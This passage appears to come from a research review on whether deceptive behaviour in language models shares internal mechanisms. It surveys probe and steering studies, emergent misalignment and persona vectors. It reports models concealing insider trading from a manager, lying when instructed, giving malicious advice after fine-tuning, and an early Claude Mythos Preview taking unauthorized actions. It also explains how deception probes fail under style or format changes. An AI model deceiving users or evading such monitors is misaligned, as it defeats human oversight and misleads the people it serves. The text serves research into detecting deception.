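| "Are you sure?", with no alternative proposed | 0.27 | 4 |

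The first three results suggest that the same heads carry a stated opinion even when the format changes. When the user expresses doubt without offering an alternative, the response depends on a substantially different set of heads. Some of these encode the model's original correct answer after the user objects, and Chen, Ying and colleagues infer that these heads suppress it. This is better evidence for two mechanisms than a difference between directions, because it comes from interventions on individual heads and suggests what each group does.

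This evidence does not yet establish a double dissociation. Researchers would have to show that the model still gives in to "Are you sure?" when the opinion heads are ablated, and still adopts a stated opinion when the suppressing heads are ablated. The two routes may also meet later, at the heads that retrieve the answer.

Whether they are degenerate again depends on how we describe the output. Both lead the model to abandon a correct answer under pressure, but one replaces it with the user's answer and the other with a wrong answer the user never suggested. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) also distinguishes models that flip to another answer from models that abandon their answer, and reports that this split varies sixfold across model families. An evaluation that scores both as "gave in" would combine them before anyone had looked for a mechanism.

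## Do deceptive outputs share a mechanism?

A model that gives up a correct answer under pressure may mislead its user even if nothing in the model favors misleading people. Researchers who study deception often face this problem because they usually start with outputs that look deceptive and then search for the cause.

### A false output and a deceptive mechanism

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) gives the example of a system that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit this to the user. If the coins are fair, the system trades and conceals it a quarter of the time. This looks deceptive even though the coins fall independently and nothing selects concealment for its effect on the user. Shkolnikov reserves the word "deceit" for output that misrepresents what the system knows, with the intent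 both to mislead someone and to achieve an objective.

A single false output does not establish that the model favored it, because a sampling program picks each answer partly at random, using the model's probabilities. Shkolnikov measured which answer Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B scored higher before sampling, and called that answer the model's preference. In one example, the models read an equipment log with seven warnings and were asked whether it recorded more than five. They sometimes preferred the true answer but output the false one. The sampling rule left a false answer possible in only 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen, and in those cases about one answer in five was false.

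A model's report about an earlier choice can also mislead researchers. In a guessing game, models had to secretly choose one of ten options and reply only "DONE". The text up to that point was identical in every run, so the model was in the same state each time and could not have been holding different choices. Yet when Shkolnikov asked what it had chosen, its answers were spread across all ten options. When the prompt itself stated the secret choice, the model assigned that option a probability of about 99.9%. A model that names different options at different times is therefore not necessarily lying, since it may never have chosen an option.

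The third experiment found better evidence of a deceptive mechanism. It used a scenario from Scheurer and colleagues in which a trading system, Alpha, receives a tip about a merger, trades on it and reports to a manager, Amy. Shkolnikov asked whether non-public information had reached Alpha, and varied whether Amy already knew. With no financial consequence either way, Gemma's preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher when Amy did not know than when she did, and Qwen's was 13 points higher. A simple error would not depend on what Amy knows. But the effect depended heavily on the question's wording. It was 59 points in Gemma and 25 in Qwen when the question was phrased positively, and only 8 points and 1 point when it was phrased negatively.

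The source of the strategy was harder to identify. Giving Alpha the objective of maximizing returns increased concealment even when concealment would forfeit the gains, so the model was not simply pursuing that objective. Shkolnikov treats this result as exploratory because the models did not represent the payoffs reliably enough. In another test, prompts gave the models a goal and a reason to conceal the tip. Adding explicit instructions on how to conceal it raised the preference for concealment by 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen. When a prompt does not supply the strategy, the model may have learned it from its training data. A learned strategy and an instructed one could use the same components, so identifying a strategy's source does not establish how the model carries it out.

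### Several routes to one sentence

Suppose Alpha answers "No" when asked about the tip. The table lists possible causes and, for each, a change that should restore the truthful answer.

| Cause of the false answer | Change that should restore the truth |
|---|---|
| Error | Make the relevant fact easier to find |
| Sampling | Always output the highest-scoring answer |
| Instruction | Remove the instruction to conceal the tip |
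| Role-play | End the fiction and ask again |
| Altered belief | Remove the text that changed what the model treats as true |
| Preference for misleading Amy | State that Amy already knows |

Several causes can operate at once. For example, a model may follow an instruction to conceal the tip, and do so more readily when Amy doesn't know about it.

Role-play is especially hard to rule out. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, examined MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie. In one prompt, the model is a Secret Service agent who guards a facility under the White House and must tell the president whether it is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro described its rigid posture and steady voice, then falsely assured the president that it was. These stage directions suggest that the model was writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked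 models whether they would be likely to encounter such prompts in real use, the larger and newer ones usually answered no. A false statement made in role-play need not be an attempt to deceive, so it is unclear whether the model was trying to deceive anyone.

A prompt can also change what a model treats as true. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then found it very difficult to make Gemini drop the claim. They argue that the prompt changed Gemini's belief about its identity. If so, the claim was false but did not contradict what Gemini believed at the time.

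Even a model that is not role-playing may mislead people by reflex. An opossum plays dead when threatened, regardless of what the predator believes, while a poker player bluffs to influence what the opponent believes. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice is probably more like the opossum. Smith and colleagues see no obvious reason for the two kinds of deception to have much in common internally, so a detector that works on one might miss the other.

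### Sixteen types of deception

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, tested whether different types of deception need different probes. Using a method from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, they had Gemma 2 9B process the same factual sentence after two different instructions, such as to pretend to be an honest person or a deceptive one. They trained a probe to predict from the activations which instruction preceded the sentence. They excluded the last five tokens, so the probe couldn't rely on whether the sentence turned out to be true.

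The team wrote instructions for 16 types of deception, including white lies, bluffs, concealment and forgery, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets of the model's own replies:

| Probe | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Generic honest or deceptive instruction | 0.689 |
| Best single probe, chosen on separate examples | 0.721 |
| Best of the 16 types for each dataset | 0.797 |

The last figure is inflated because the team chose each winner after seeing its results. To check how much this mattered, they chose the best probe on half of a dataset and tested it on the other half. It ranked first again 45% of the time, compared with 6.25% by chance, so at least some of the specialization is real.

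The largest gain, from 0.374 to 0.697, was on MASK questions about known facts. But an AUROC of 0.374 means that the generic probe tended to rank honest replies as more deceptive than dishonest ones. Reversing its scores would give 0.626, so most of the gain could come from correcting the direction of the ranking. One example suggests why the ranking was reversed. The model played a Boeing spokesperson whose instructions allowed it to omit damaging information, and the generic probe flagged a truthful reply. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that this probe may respond to telling the truth when the role calls for a lie.

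They also created a dataset for each of the 16 types, so they knew in advance which probe should do best. The matched probe ranked in the top three in 8 of 16 cases, while random rankings would put it there in 3. It beat the generic probe in 12 cases. For some types, such as evasion and forgery, many of the other probes also did well. The scores of six probes, including those for evasion, forgery and white lies, had an average correlation of 0.85, while the counterfeit probe's scores were less correlated with the others. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that deception is heterogeneous, but acknowledge that part of what the probes detect may be a shared signal of deceptive intent.

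The evidence that this signal represents intent is indirect. Across 2,000 probes, the choice of instruction explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the subject matter of the facts explained 2.5%. In Llama 3.3 70B, the choice of instruction explained 71.0%. The team infers that the probes detect intent rather than content. But the paired training examples have identical sentences and differ only in the instruction, so a probe could learn any effect of that instruction, not only intent.

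A bluff and a white lie are also different outputs. If different mechanisms produce them, "deception" is a heterogeneous category, which is not the same as degeneracy. A closer test of degeneracy would compare lies of the same type that have different causes.

### Lying with and without an instruction

Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared the two kinds of deception in Llama-3.1-70B. Each prompt contained a scenario, a relevant fact and a question about it. In the instructed set, the prompt also contained an instruction to be honest or deceptive. In the spontaneous set, the prompt contained an incentive to deceive but no instruction, and another model judged whether the reply was honest. Luikham also separated fabrication (stating something false) from omission (leaving out something important).

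One set of probes only had to distinguish honest from deceptive replies, while another had to identify the type of deception:

| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC, honest vs. deceptive | Fabrications identified | Omissions identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Instructed | 1.000 | 100% | 100% |
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 0.999 | 100% | 92% |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 0.981 | 92.5% | 77.1% |
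| Instructed | Spontaneous | 0.918 | 16.4% | 39.3% |

Probes trained on spontaneous deception transferred almost perfectly to instructed deception, but probes trained on instructed deception did not transfer as well in the other direction. The instructed-deception probe correctly classified 99.5% of honest replies but missed most of the deceptive ones. Spontaneous lies may produce a weaker version of the same signal, too weak to reach a threshold set on instructed lies. Consistent with this, AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold, fell much less. The two measures are not exactly comparable, though, because the best AUROC came from an instructed-deception probe trained on activations at the end of the prompt instead of during the reply.

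During the reply, the instructed and spontaneous directions had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission. We would expect values like these if each direction combined a shared signal with a specific one of similar strength. Suppose the directions are $s + t_1$ and $s + t_2$, where $s$, $t_1$ and $t_2$ have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Their cosine similarity is then 0.5, as it is for two refusal directions that share only their benign prompts. A probe that uses the first direction gives its own kind of lie a score of 2 and the other kind a score of 1. It detects both, but noise is more likely to hide the second. Shared and specific signals can therefore coexist, and researchers may emphasize either one depending on how noisy their data are.

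Luikham next steered the model and had another model rate the replies for deception from 0 to 100. On spontaneous prompts, the instructed direction raised the fabrication score from 6 to 85, while the spontaneous direction raised it only to 46. For omission, the spontaneous direction did slightly better, raising the score from 50 to 88, while the instructed direction raised it to 76. So instructed directions worked better mostly for fabrication. The model had produced few spontaneous fabrications, which may have made the spontaneous fabrication direction less accurate.

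Probes detected deception best during the reply, but the most effective steering directions came from the last token of the prompt. At that token, a probe trained and tested on spontaneous deception scored only 0.604, possibly because the reply was not yet determined. As in Shkolnikov's guessing game, the same state can lead to different sampled outputs, which would leave a probe with little to detect. Steering could still shift the probabilities toward one output.

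The instructed and spontaneous directions were nearly orthogonal at the end of the prompt (similarities of 0.05 and 0.01), yet each affected deception in both settings. They may be separate signals that influence a common later stage, as seems to happen in refusal. But Luikham measured these similarities at layer 35 and steered layers 19–32, where the directions may be more alike.

### Evidence for a shared signature

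A model that lies about something it knows might differ internally from one that is simply wrong. Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, tested this by training two kinds of GPT-2 model. One kind learned to answer questions correctly when the prompt didn't contain a trigger, and wrongly when it did. The other, the "naive liar", learned only the wrong answers. Both could then give the same false reply, but only the first had also learned the correct answer.

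Nyoma compared them using residual rank, which measures how poorly a few directions summarize the activations. Arrange the activations in a matrix with one row per token, and let $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ be its singular values, which measure how much of the matrix lies along each of its main directions. The residual rank is

$$1 - \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{8}\sigma_i}{\sum_i \sigma_i}.$$

In GPT-2 small, the score averaged 0.165 when the first model gave a triggered false answer, 0.077 for the naive liar and 0.076 for honest answers. Nyoma interprets the difference as a conflict between what the model knows and what it outputs. But the score also depends on prompt length. A matrix has no more singular values than rows, so a prompt of eight tokens always scores 0, and longer prompts tend to score higher. The GPT-2 comparison didn't control for this, and the deceptive prompts were longer because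 only they contained the trigger. In a later test on Qwen2.5-1.5B, Nyoma matched the prompt lengths, and all 20 lies still scored higher than the honest answers.

The transfer tests are more relevant to whether deception has a common signature. They used three models from different families: Qwen2.5-1.5B, SmolLM2-1.7B and Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters). Because the models have different activation spaces, Nyoma described each activation by its cosine similarities to the same model's activations on 48 neutral prompts. Each activation became a list of 48 numbers that could be compared across models, so a probe trained on one model could classify replies from another.

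| Difference between training and test | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Model family | 0.933 |
| Format of the lie (role-play or bluffing game) | 0.873 |
| Model family and format | 0.821 |
| Language (from English to Russian, Chinese, Spanish or German) | 1.000 |

The language result, which comes from Qwen alone, stayed at 1.000 after Nyoma padded the honest prompts to match the length of the deceptive ones. Transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2 also remained high, at 0.87 to 0.90. But transfer involving Phi-3 collapsed or reversed, and one score fell from 0.96 to nearly 0. The padding distorted Phi-3's activations more than the other models', so it is unclear whether Phi-3's original transfer scores depended on prompt length.

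Every lie in these tests followed an instruction. In the bluffing game, the model invented the false answer, but the prompt told it to make the user believe something false. A probe could therefore succeed by detecting a request to say something false in a game, and that request could have a similar representation across languages and models. Matching prompt lengths doesn't remove the difference in meaning between prompts that make this request and prompts that don't.

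Nyoma also found that the direction did not control lying. Adding it removed the correct answer on all eight test questions, which at first looked like lying. But the text was incoherent, with "Harmony" in place of Mercury, for example, and none of the eight outputs contained a plausible false answer. Subtracting the direction from deceptive runs never restored the true answer.

### Twelve heads in Llama

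In *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025), Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues found components that control instructed lies. They asked Llama-3.1-8B factual questions, such as the capital of Australia, with and without an instruction to lie. The model processes several formatting markers between the user's question and its reply. When the team converted the activations at these markers into token predictions, they found candidate lies such as "Sydney" and "Melbourne".

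Disabling MLPs at the markers in roughly the first 15 layers often made the model answer truthfully. The team blocked attention between selected positions to trace how the lie formed. Information from the subject of the question reached the markers around layer 10, and information from the words requesting a lie reached them around layers 11–12. The combined information then reached the last position around layer 13. The team reports that truthful answers did not rely on the markers in this way.

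They then built up a list of heads whose removal most reduced lying. They used questions that the model rarely got wrong when it tried to be truthful but nearly always answered falsely when told to lie. Disabling 12 of the model's 1,024 heads reduced lying to about the rate of ordinary errors. This is strong evidence that instructed lies depend on a small group of heads, at least for these questions.

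However, some of these heads may carry the instruction to lie rather than construct the lie. Removing them would then stop instructed lies but not spontaneous ones. Huan and colleagues also tested ablation on longer replies, but in their example, a made-up biography of Jeff Bezos, the model was still instructed to lie.

When they steered the model toward honesty, the share of honest answers to prompts that asked for lies rose from 20% to 60%. The steering also made a simulated salesperson, whose only motive was to sell a product, more honest but usually less successful. The team also steered between white and malicious lies, and between omission and false statements, and concluded that types of lies are separable inside the model. They assumed that each pair lay at opposite ends of one direction. Steering a reply about a burnt cake toward malice made it more insulting, but a change in tone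 could explain this without a separate mechanism for malicious lies.

### Probes in unfamiliar settings

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, changed the situation more drastically. The study used Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters and three datasets: factual questions with an instruction to answer falsely, role-play that required deception, and examples from MASK in which the model's answer contradicted its estimated belief. Probes scored at least 0.98 on the dataset they were trained on, but often failed on the others:

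| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC, 4B model | AUROC, 27B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Role-play | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Factual | MASK | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Role-play | Factual | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Role-play | MASK | 0.85 | 0.22 |
| MASK | Factual | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| MASK | Role-play | 0.49 | 0.50 |

A score as low as 0.15 suggests that the probe had learned a feature with the opposite association in MASK, like statement length in the earlier example. Retraining each probe at the layer that worked best for the test dataset did not help on average in the two larger models.

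Kumar also rejects the idea that deception has a single direction, partly because probes limited to the first principal component (the direction in which activations vary most) scored only 0.61 to 0.80. That test is weak because an ordinary linear probe also scores activations along one direction, and it achieved at least 0.998 on the same factual dataset. The transfer failures are better evidence against a single direction shared by all three datasets.

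Changing the model's style could also make a probe fail. When the 27B model had to write like a pirate, a poet or a robot, among other styles, the probe's average AUROC fell from 0.993 to 0.485. A second probe, trained on four of these styles, scored 0.983 on four others. Kumar attributes the original drop to narrow training data, but the second experiment also used a different layer. At that layer, a probe trained without any of the styles scored 0.921 on the same four test styles, so most of the recovery may have come from the change of layer.

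The most revealing test compared failed lies with successful ones. In 29–41% of the supposedly deceptive factual examples, the model gave the correct answer despite the instruction to answer falsely. In the 27B model, the probe scored 0.998 on these examples and 1.000 on successful lies, so it was detecting that the model was under a deceptive instruction, regardless of what the model output. This could be useful for monitoring intent, but the result fits equally well with a probe that only recognizes the type of prompt.

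### What one detector would require

One detector can work on new kinds of deception only if something consistent happens whenever a model deceives. Smith and colleagues describe several possibilities. The easiest would be a single internal feature that is always active during deception. Current models also tend to write out their reasoning when they carry out complicated deceptive plans, so a monitor could detect those plans from the text alone.

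At the other extreme, they imagine a model that is just an enormous table of stored replies. Some of its replies would be deceptive, but its internals would contain no common pattern to detect. A more realistic difficulty is that deception could be a regularity in behavior without a corresponding feature inside the model. For example, a chess program may often make a certain kind of attack. An opponent can recognize the pattern, but the program may have no component for that attack, because it chooses each move through a separate search of possible positions.

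However, a detector can work even if deceptive outputs don't share a single mechanism. Smith and colleagues note that the feature could be a by-product of deception rather than a cause. Suppose an instruction and an incentive lead to a false statement by different routes, but in both cases the model represents the conflict between the statement and a fact it knows. One probe could detect that conflict in both cases, even though disabling either route would leave the other intact. The same probe might miss deception by omission, where nothing in the reply is false.

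### Reconciling the results

Much of the disagreement between these studies could come from how they sampled deception.

| Study | Change between training and test | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Nyoma | Topic, language, model, type of game | Mostly successful |
| Luikham | Instruction or incentive, in similar scenarios | Nearly perfect in one direction, weaker in the other |
| Natarajan and colleagues | Type of deception and situation | Uneven |
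| Kumar | Factual questions, role-play, pressure to lie | Mostly unsuccessful |

Nyoma's probes transferred across languages and models, but the task was nearly always to answer a short factual question falsely as part of a game. Kumar changed the task itself. A signal could be stable across topics and languages but not across situations, which would also fit Natarajan and colleagues' finding that the subject of the training facts hardly mattered. Model size can't explain the difference, because Kumar's probes also transferred poorly in the 1B and 4B models.

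Similar scenarios may also explain why Luikham's instructed probes transferred to spontaneous deception while Kumar's factual probes failed on MASK. Luikham used the same layout in both sets, with a scenario, a fact and a question. In Kumar's study, the layout and the reason for lying both changed, so either change could have caused the failure.

It is less clear what the shared signal represents. Nyoma, Kumar and Natarajan and colleagues mostly trained probes on prompts that asked for deception, so a signal of "intent" could be a response to the request. Luikham's spontaneous probes avoid this problem because their training data contained no instructions to lie, and they still identified instructed lies almost perfectly. But these probes used activations from the reply, so they may have detected a mismatch between the reply and the fact in the prompt. That would help explain why they were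 worst at identifying spontaneous omissions.

The steering studies used different models and methods, so Nyoma's failure to produce coherent lies in a 1.5B model does not show that larger models lack a direction that controls lying. Nyoma required a specific, plausible false answer, while Luikham used a graded rating. Luikham steered 14 layers of a 70B model, and Huan and colleagues steered six layers of an 8B model.

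None of these studies has established two mechanisms for the same kind of lie. Fabrication with and without an instruction is the most promising case, but steering directions from either setting affected both, which suggests that the two share at least part of a mechanism. Researchers could test this by disabling the 12 heads that Huan and colleagues found and checking whether Llama-3.1-8B still fabricates when it has an incentive but no instruction. If it does, they could complete a double dissociation by finding a second group of heads whose removal stops those fabrications but not instructed ones.

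## Can one mechanism serve several behaviors?

A group of heads that produces lies the model is instructed to tell may also contribute to behaviors unrelated to lying, which would make the heads multifunctional. An experiment that measures only lying won't reveal these other roles. If multifunctionality is as common as degeneracy, the relation between mechanisms and behaviors is many-to-many.

### Reuse and superposition

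A component can serve several tasks in two different ways. One is reuse, in which the tasks need the same operation. For example, an attention head that copies whatever it attends to could help a model repeat a name in one task and a color in another.

The other is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons by spreading the features over shared neurons. Suppose two neurons represent three unrelated features:

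| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| French text | 1 | 0 |
| Chess | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Anger | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A later component reads a feature by multiplying the neurons' activations by that feature's two numbers, adding the results, and replacing a negative total with zero. If the text is about chess, the reading is 1 for chess and 0 for French and anger, so the arrangement works as long as the features rarely occur together. Setting neuron 1 to zero lowers the reading for French from 1 to 0, and the readings for chess and anger from 1 to 0.75. Neuron 1 therefore matters for all three features, although they share no operation.

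Researchers can often separate superposed features by removing a direction instead of a whole neuron. In a model with thousands of dimensions, the directions can be nearly at right angles. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.1, removing one leaves $1 - 0.1^2 = 99\%$ of the other's reading. This method can't separate tasks that reuse the same operation, because removing the operation disables it in every task that needs it.

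### Heads that appear in two circuits

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) reports an early test of reuse in GPT-2 medium. It compares IOI with Colored Objects, a task in which the prompt lists objects on a table, such as an orange textbook, a red puzzle and a purple cup, and the model must give the color of one of them. The prompts for the two tasks have little in common, but both require the model to pick one item from several in the prompt. The two circuits shared about 78% of their attention heads and largely used the same process.

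A high overlap is only informative if unrelated tasks overlap less. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied six tasks in five models, including addition, IOI and school science questions. For each task, they ablated its own circuit, then the circuits of the other five tasks. When the circuits consisted of whole heads and MLPs, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy hardly more than ablating another task's circuit. The difference was 0.7 percentage points with one search method and 5.4 with another. Most of the shared components were MLPs, which may perform computations that nearly every task needs.

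In circuits of individual MLP neurons, by contrast, ablating a task's own neurons damaged performance on that task far more than ablating another task's neurons did, but few of the same neurons recurred from prompt to prompt. Neurons that appeared in the circuits for at least half of a task's prompts made up only about 4% of a typical prompt's circuit, compared with 78–89% for whole components. Li and Subramani mention superposition as one possible reason for these results.

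The search method also had a large effect on overlap. The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23, while a single method's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. The number of shared components may therefore depend more on the method than on the tasks.

### Separate systems for language and reasoning?

Some neuroscientists argue that the brain has a language network, a set of regions that responds to language but not to mathematics, music or code. Mahowald and colleagues drew a related distinction between formal competence, getting the form of language right, and functional competence, using language together with reasoning or knowledge of the world. They suggested that language models might improve if the two were as separate in models as in the brain.

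Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, looked for such a separation in Llama 3, Gemma 2, Mistral, OLMo and Qwen models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They used five tasks of each kind:

| Formal | Functional |
|---|---|
| Make a verb agree with its subject | Identify the indirect object (IOI) |
| Choose "he" or "she" to match a noun | Track which box holds an object |
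| Choose between "never" and "ever" | Recall the color of a listed object |
| Name a category ("Roses are a type of") | Complete a range of years |
| Form the plural of an invented word | Name a country's capital |

Hanna and colleagues count IOI as a functional task, though it may look like a grammar task, because the model has to represent the situation and use the fact that people don't give things to themselves. They built each task's circuit from the highest-ranked edges, including enough to recover at least 85% of the model's performance. They then measured how many edges two circuits shared and how well one task's circuit performed the other task.

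| Tasks compared | Median overlap of edges | Median faithfulness on the other task |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on the direction |

These overlaps are well above chance, since two random circuits with 2% of the edges each would overlap by about 0.01. But formal circuits overlap only slightly more with one another than with functional ones, so there is no sign of a distinct language region. IOI, box tracking and Colored Objects overlapped more, averaging 0.27, which supports Merullo and colleagues' earlier finding that related tasks reuse components. Every circuit included every MLP. Hanna and colleagues call this shared network an "MLP backbone", but excluding it lowered the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10.

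The transfer results are stronger evidence for a separation. When Hanna and colleagues grouped tasks by which circuits could perform them, all the formal tasks fell into one group, and the division was clearer for circuits of whole components or neurons. However, one formal task's circuit typically recovers only about a tenth of the model's performance on another (a faithfulness of 0.11). Formal tasks may share some operations, but these circuits are far from a single language system.

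Transfer results like these cannot establish a double dissociation. To show one, researchers would have to disable the formal mechanisms in an otherwise intact model without impairing reasoning, and then do the reverse. Li and Subramani's ablations suggest that disabling whole components is too coarse for this, because removing one task's circuit can damage unrelated tasks just as much.

### The same head in a different role

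A head used in two tasks may do different things in each. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, tested this with prompts that stated whether each of three links existed: from A to B, from B to C, and directly from A to C. They kept these facts the same but changed the instruction, asking either whether there was a path from A through B to C or whether there was a direct link from A to C.

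The researchers slightly changed one head's output and measured the response in later parts of the model. In Falcon-H1-1.5B, switching the instruction from the path to the direct link more than doubled the head's influence on one later head, from 0.0107 to 0.0238, and nearly eliminated its influence on another, from −0.0145 to 0.0010.

In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B, Mohapatra and Bassett then left the instruction alone and added a vector to early activations that made the model read a different fact. The same later heads now responded to that fact, and their effects on later components also changed. The first change alone could still be described as a single function, fetching whichever fact the task requires. To measure the second, they estimated for each prompt how a change in one head would affect another, with and without the added vector. Using the estimate for the matching condition instead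 of the average of the two reduced the squared prediction error by 53.6% in Gemma, but by only 5.0% in Qwen.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset, provides a stronger candidate for one mechanism with many harmful outputs. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment.

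Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect by training models on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When they asked a model trained on bad car advice for ways to make money quickly, it suggested robbing a bank. To find the cause, they used an SAE with 2.1 million latents and selected the 1,000 whose activation rose most after fine-tuning. They steered GPT-4o with each and kept the ten that most strongly produced misaligned answers.

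The strongest of the ten features, which the team named "toxic persona", responds to text by morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o caused misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed such answers. Many of the other nine relate to sarcasm. The team suggests that a model learns to imitate many characters during its original training, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it, along with their other habits.

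If so, a persona is one mechanism that serves several behaviors. But the latents were not interchangeable. Steering with the toxic persona made the model recommend more illegal acts but did not increase factual errors, while a latent for sarcasm and satire could increase them. Training on obviously wrong advice tended to activate sarcasm latents, and training on subtly wrong advice tended to activate one for understatement. The relation between latents and behaviors was therefore many-to-many even within one model family, although the ten latents may not be ten separate mechanisms.

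### One underlying direction or several?

Soligo and colleagues (2025) proposed a simpler explanation. They used average activations to compute a misalignment direction for each of several fine-tuned models. Directions from models trained on different datasets mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8, and a direction from one model could suppress misalignment in another.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, repeated the comparison with a wider range of training data:

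| Base model | Training data compared | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes in art and music | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice rewritten as code | 0.46 |

The last row suggests that the data's format accounts for part of the difference, since the content stayed the same. Li and colleagues also removed directions from the Olmo model trained on medical advice. Removing that model's own direction lowered its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.3%. So there is no single direction whose removal reduces emergent misalignment in every case.

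They also reject the idea that fine-tuning gives a model a general evil persona. Their fine-tuned models behaved worst on prompts whose activations, before fine-tuning, were close to those for the training data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average correlation between distance from the training data and harmful behavior was −0.73. Models that were only instructed to be evil showed no consistent pattern of this kind. The correlation doesn't rule out a persona as the cause, though, because fine-tuning could strengthen a persona more on prompts that resemble the training data.

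Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for common attention heads. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B on bad medical, financial or sports advice, and ranked 368 heads in each by how much they moved the activations toward that copy's misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies. If the rankings were unrelated, we would expect about 0.001 shared heads. The team then replaced the outputs of each copy's top five heads with those of the original model:

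| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The heads clearly matter, but the medical copy kept more than half of its misalignment, so other parts of the model must contribute. Haseeb and Tahir also swapped the outputs of the three shared heads between copies. The replacements recovered 59–119% of the original heads' effect on the copy's preference for misaligned answers. This is fairly good evidence of a shared function, though it comes from only nine prompts.

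All three copies came from the same base model and were trained on advice. Li and colleagues also found similar directions for this kind of data, so the two studies are compatible. Replacing the same heads in a copy trained on insecure code would be a harder test.

A shared cause need not affect every behavior equally. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measured eight behaviors separately and found that the rise in deception after fine-tuning was especially consistent, while the other changes varied considerably between models. Some results may also depend on incidental properties of the training data. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), misaligned models seemed to recover almost immediately after a few good examples, largely because the good and bad examples differed in length.

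### Persona vectors and their side effects

Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025) developed a direct way to control character traits. Their method, described in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), uses a description of a trait to produce replies that show the trait and replies that don't. The difference between the average activations for the two groups is the trait's persona vector. Engineers can monitor activations along this vector, or subtract it to suppress the trait.

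Subtracting one trait's vector can also change another trait. If vectors $u$ and $v$ have length 1 and cosine similarity $s$, then

$$(x - \alpha u) \cdot v = x \cdot v - \alpha s.$$

With $\alpha = 4$ and $s = 0.5$, the activation's component along $v$ falls by 2, even though the engineer meant to change only $u$. Using $u - sv$ instead would leave the component along $v$ unchanged at that layer, but later layers might still combine the two signals.

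Researchers cannot predict from geometry alone how much behavior will change, so they have to measure other traits after steering. The toxic persona, for example, affected some kinds of misbehavior much more than others. Persona directions can also influence the behaviors in earlier sections. Zhong and Li found one that gates refusal, and *Playing Devil's Advocate* found that vectors for certain roles reduce sycophancy.

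### A matrix of mechanisms and behaviors

A table with a row for each mechanism and a column for each behavior can represent both degeneracy and multifunctionality. In this invented example, each entry is the share of cases in which a behavior stops after researchers disable one mechanism:

| Mechanism disabled | Refusing a harmful request | Agreeing with a false claim | Lying when told to |
|---|---|---|---|
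| Assistant persona | 40% | 30% | 10% |
| Harm signal | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| Heads that carry the user's views and instructions | 0% | 60% | 90% |

We can't identify the mechanism from a refusal alone, because either the persona or the harm signal could have caused it. We also can't infer a specific behavior from an active persona, because the persona can affect several, so a monitor that treated it as a sign of lying would raise false alarms. To determine how a mechanism affects a behavior, researchers have to intervene on that mechanism while measuring that behavior.

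The entries in a column also need not add up to 100%, because they aren't shares of responsibility. The refusal column adds up to 110%, so at least 10% of refusals stop after either intervention, which means they need both mechanisms. The false-agreement column adds up to 90%, so at least 10% of those cases persist when researchers disable either mechanism alone. As with the two brain systems in the lesion table, researchers would have to disable the persona and the heads together to find out whether either one is enough.

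## Can a single labeled feature stand for a behavior with several mechanisms?

A one-word label on a single feature leaves a lot out if one mechanism can affect many behaviors and one behavior can have many mechanisms. Developers still use such labels to interpret what their models do. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes an example from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. When early versions of the model took unauthorized actions, Anthropic found that features related to concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active.

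How much such a label can support depends on its use:

| Use of the label | Question | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
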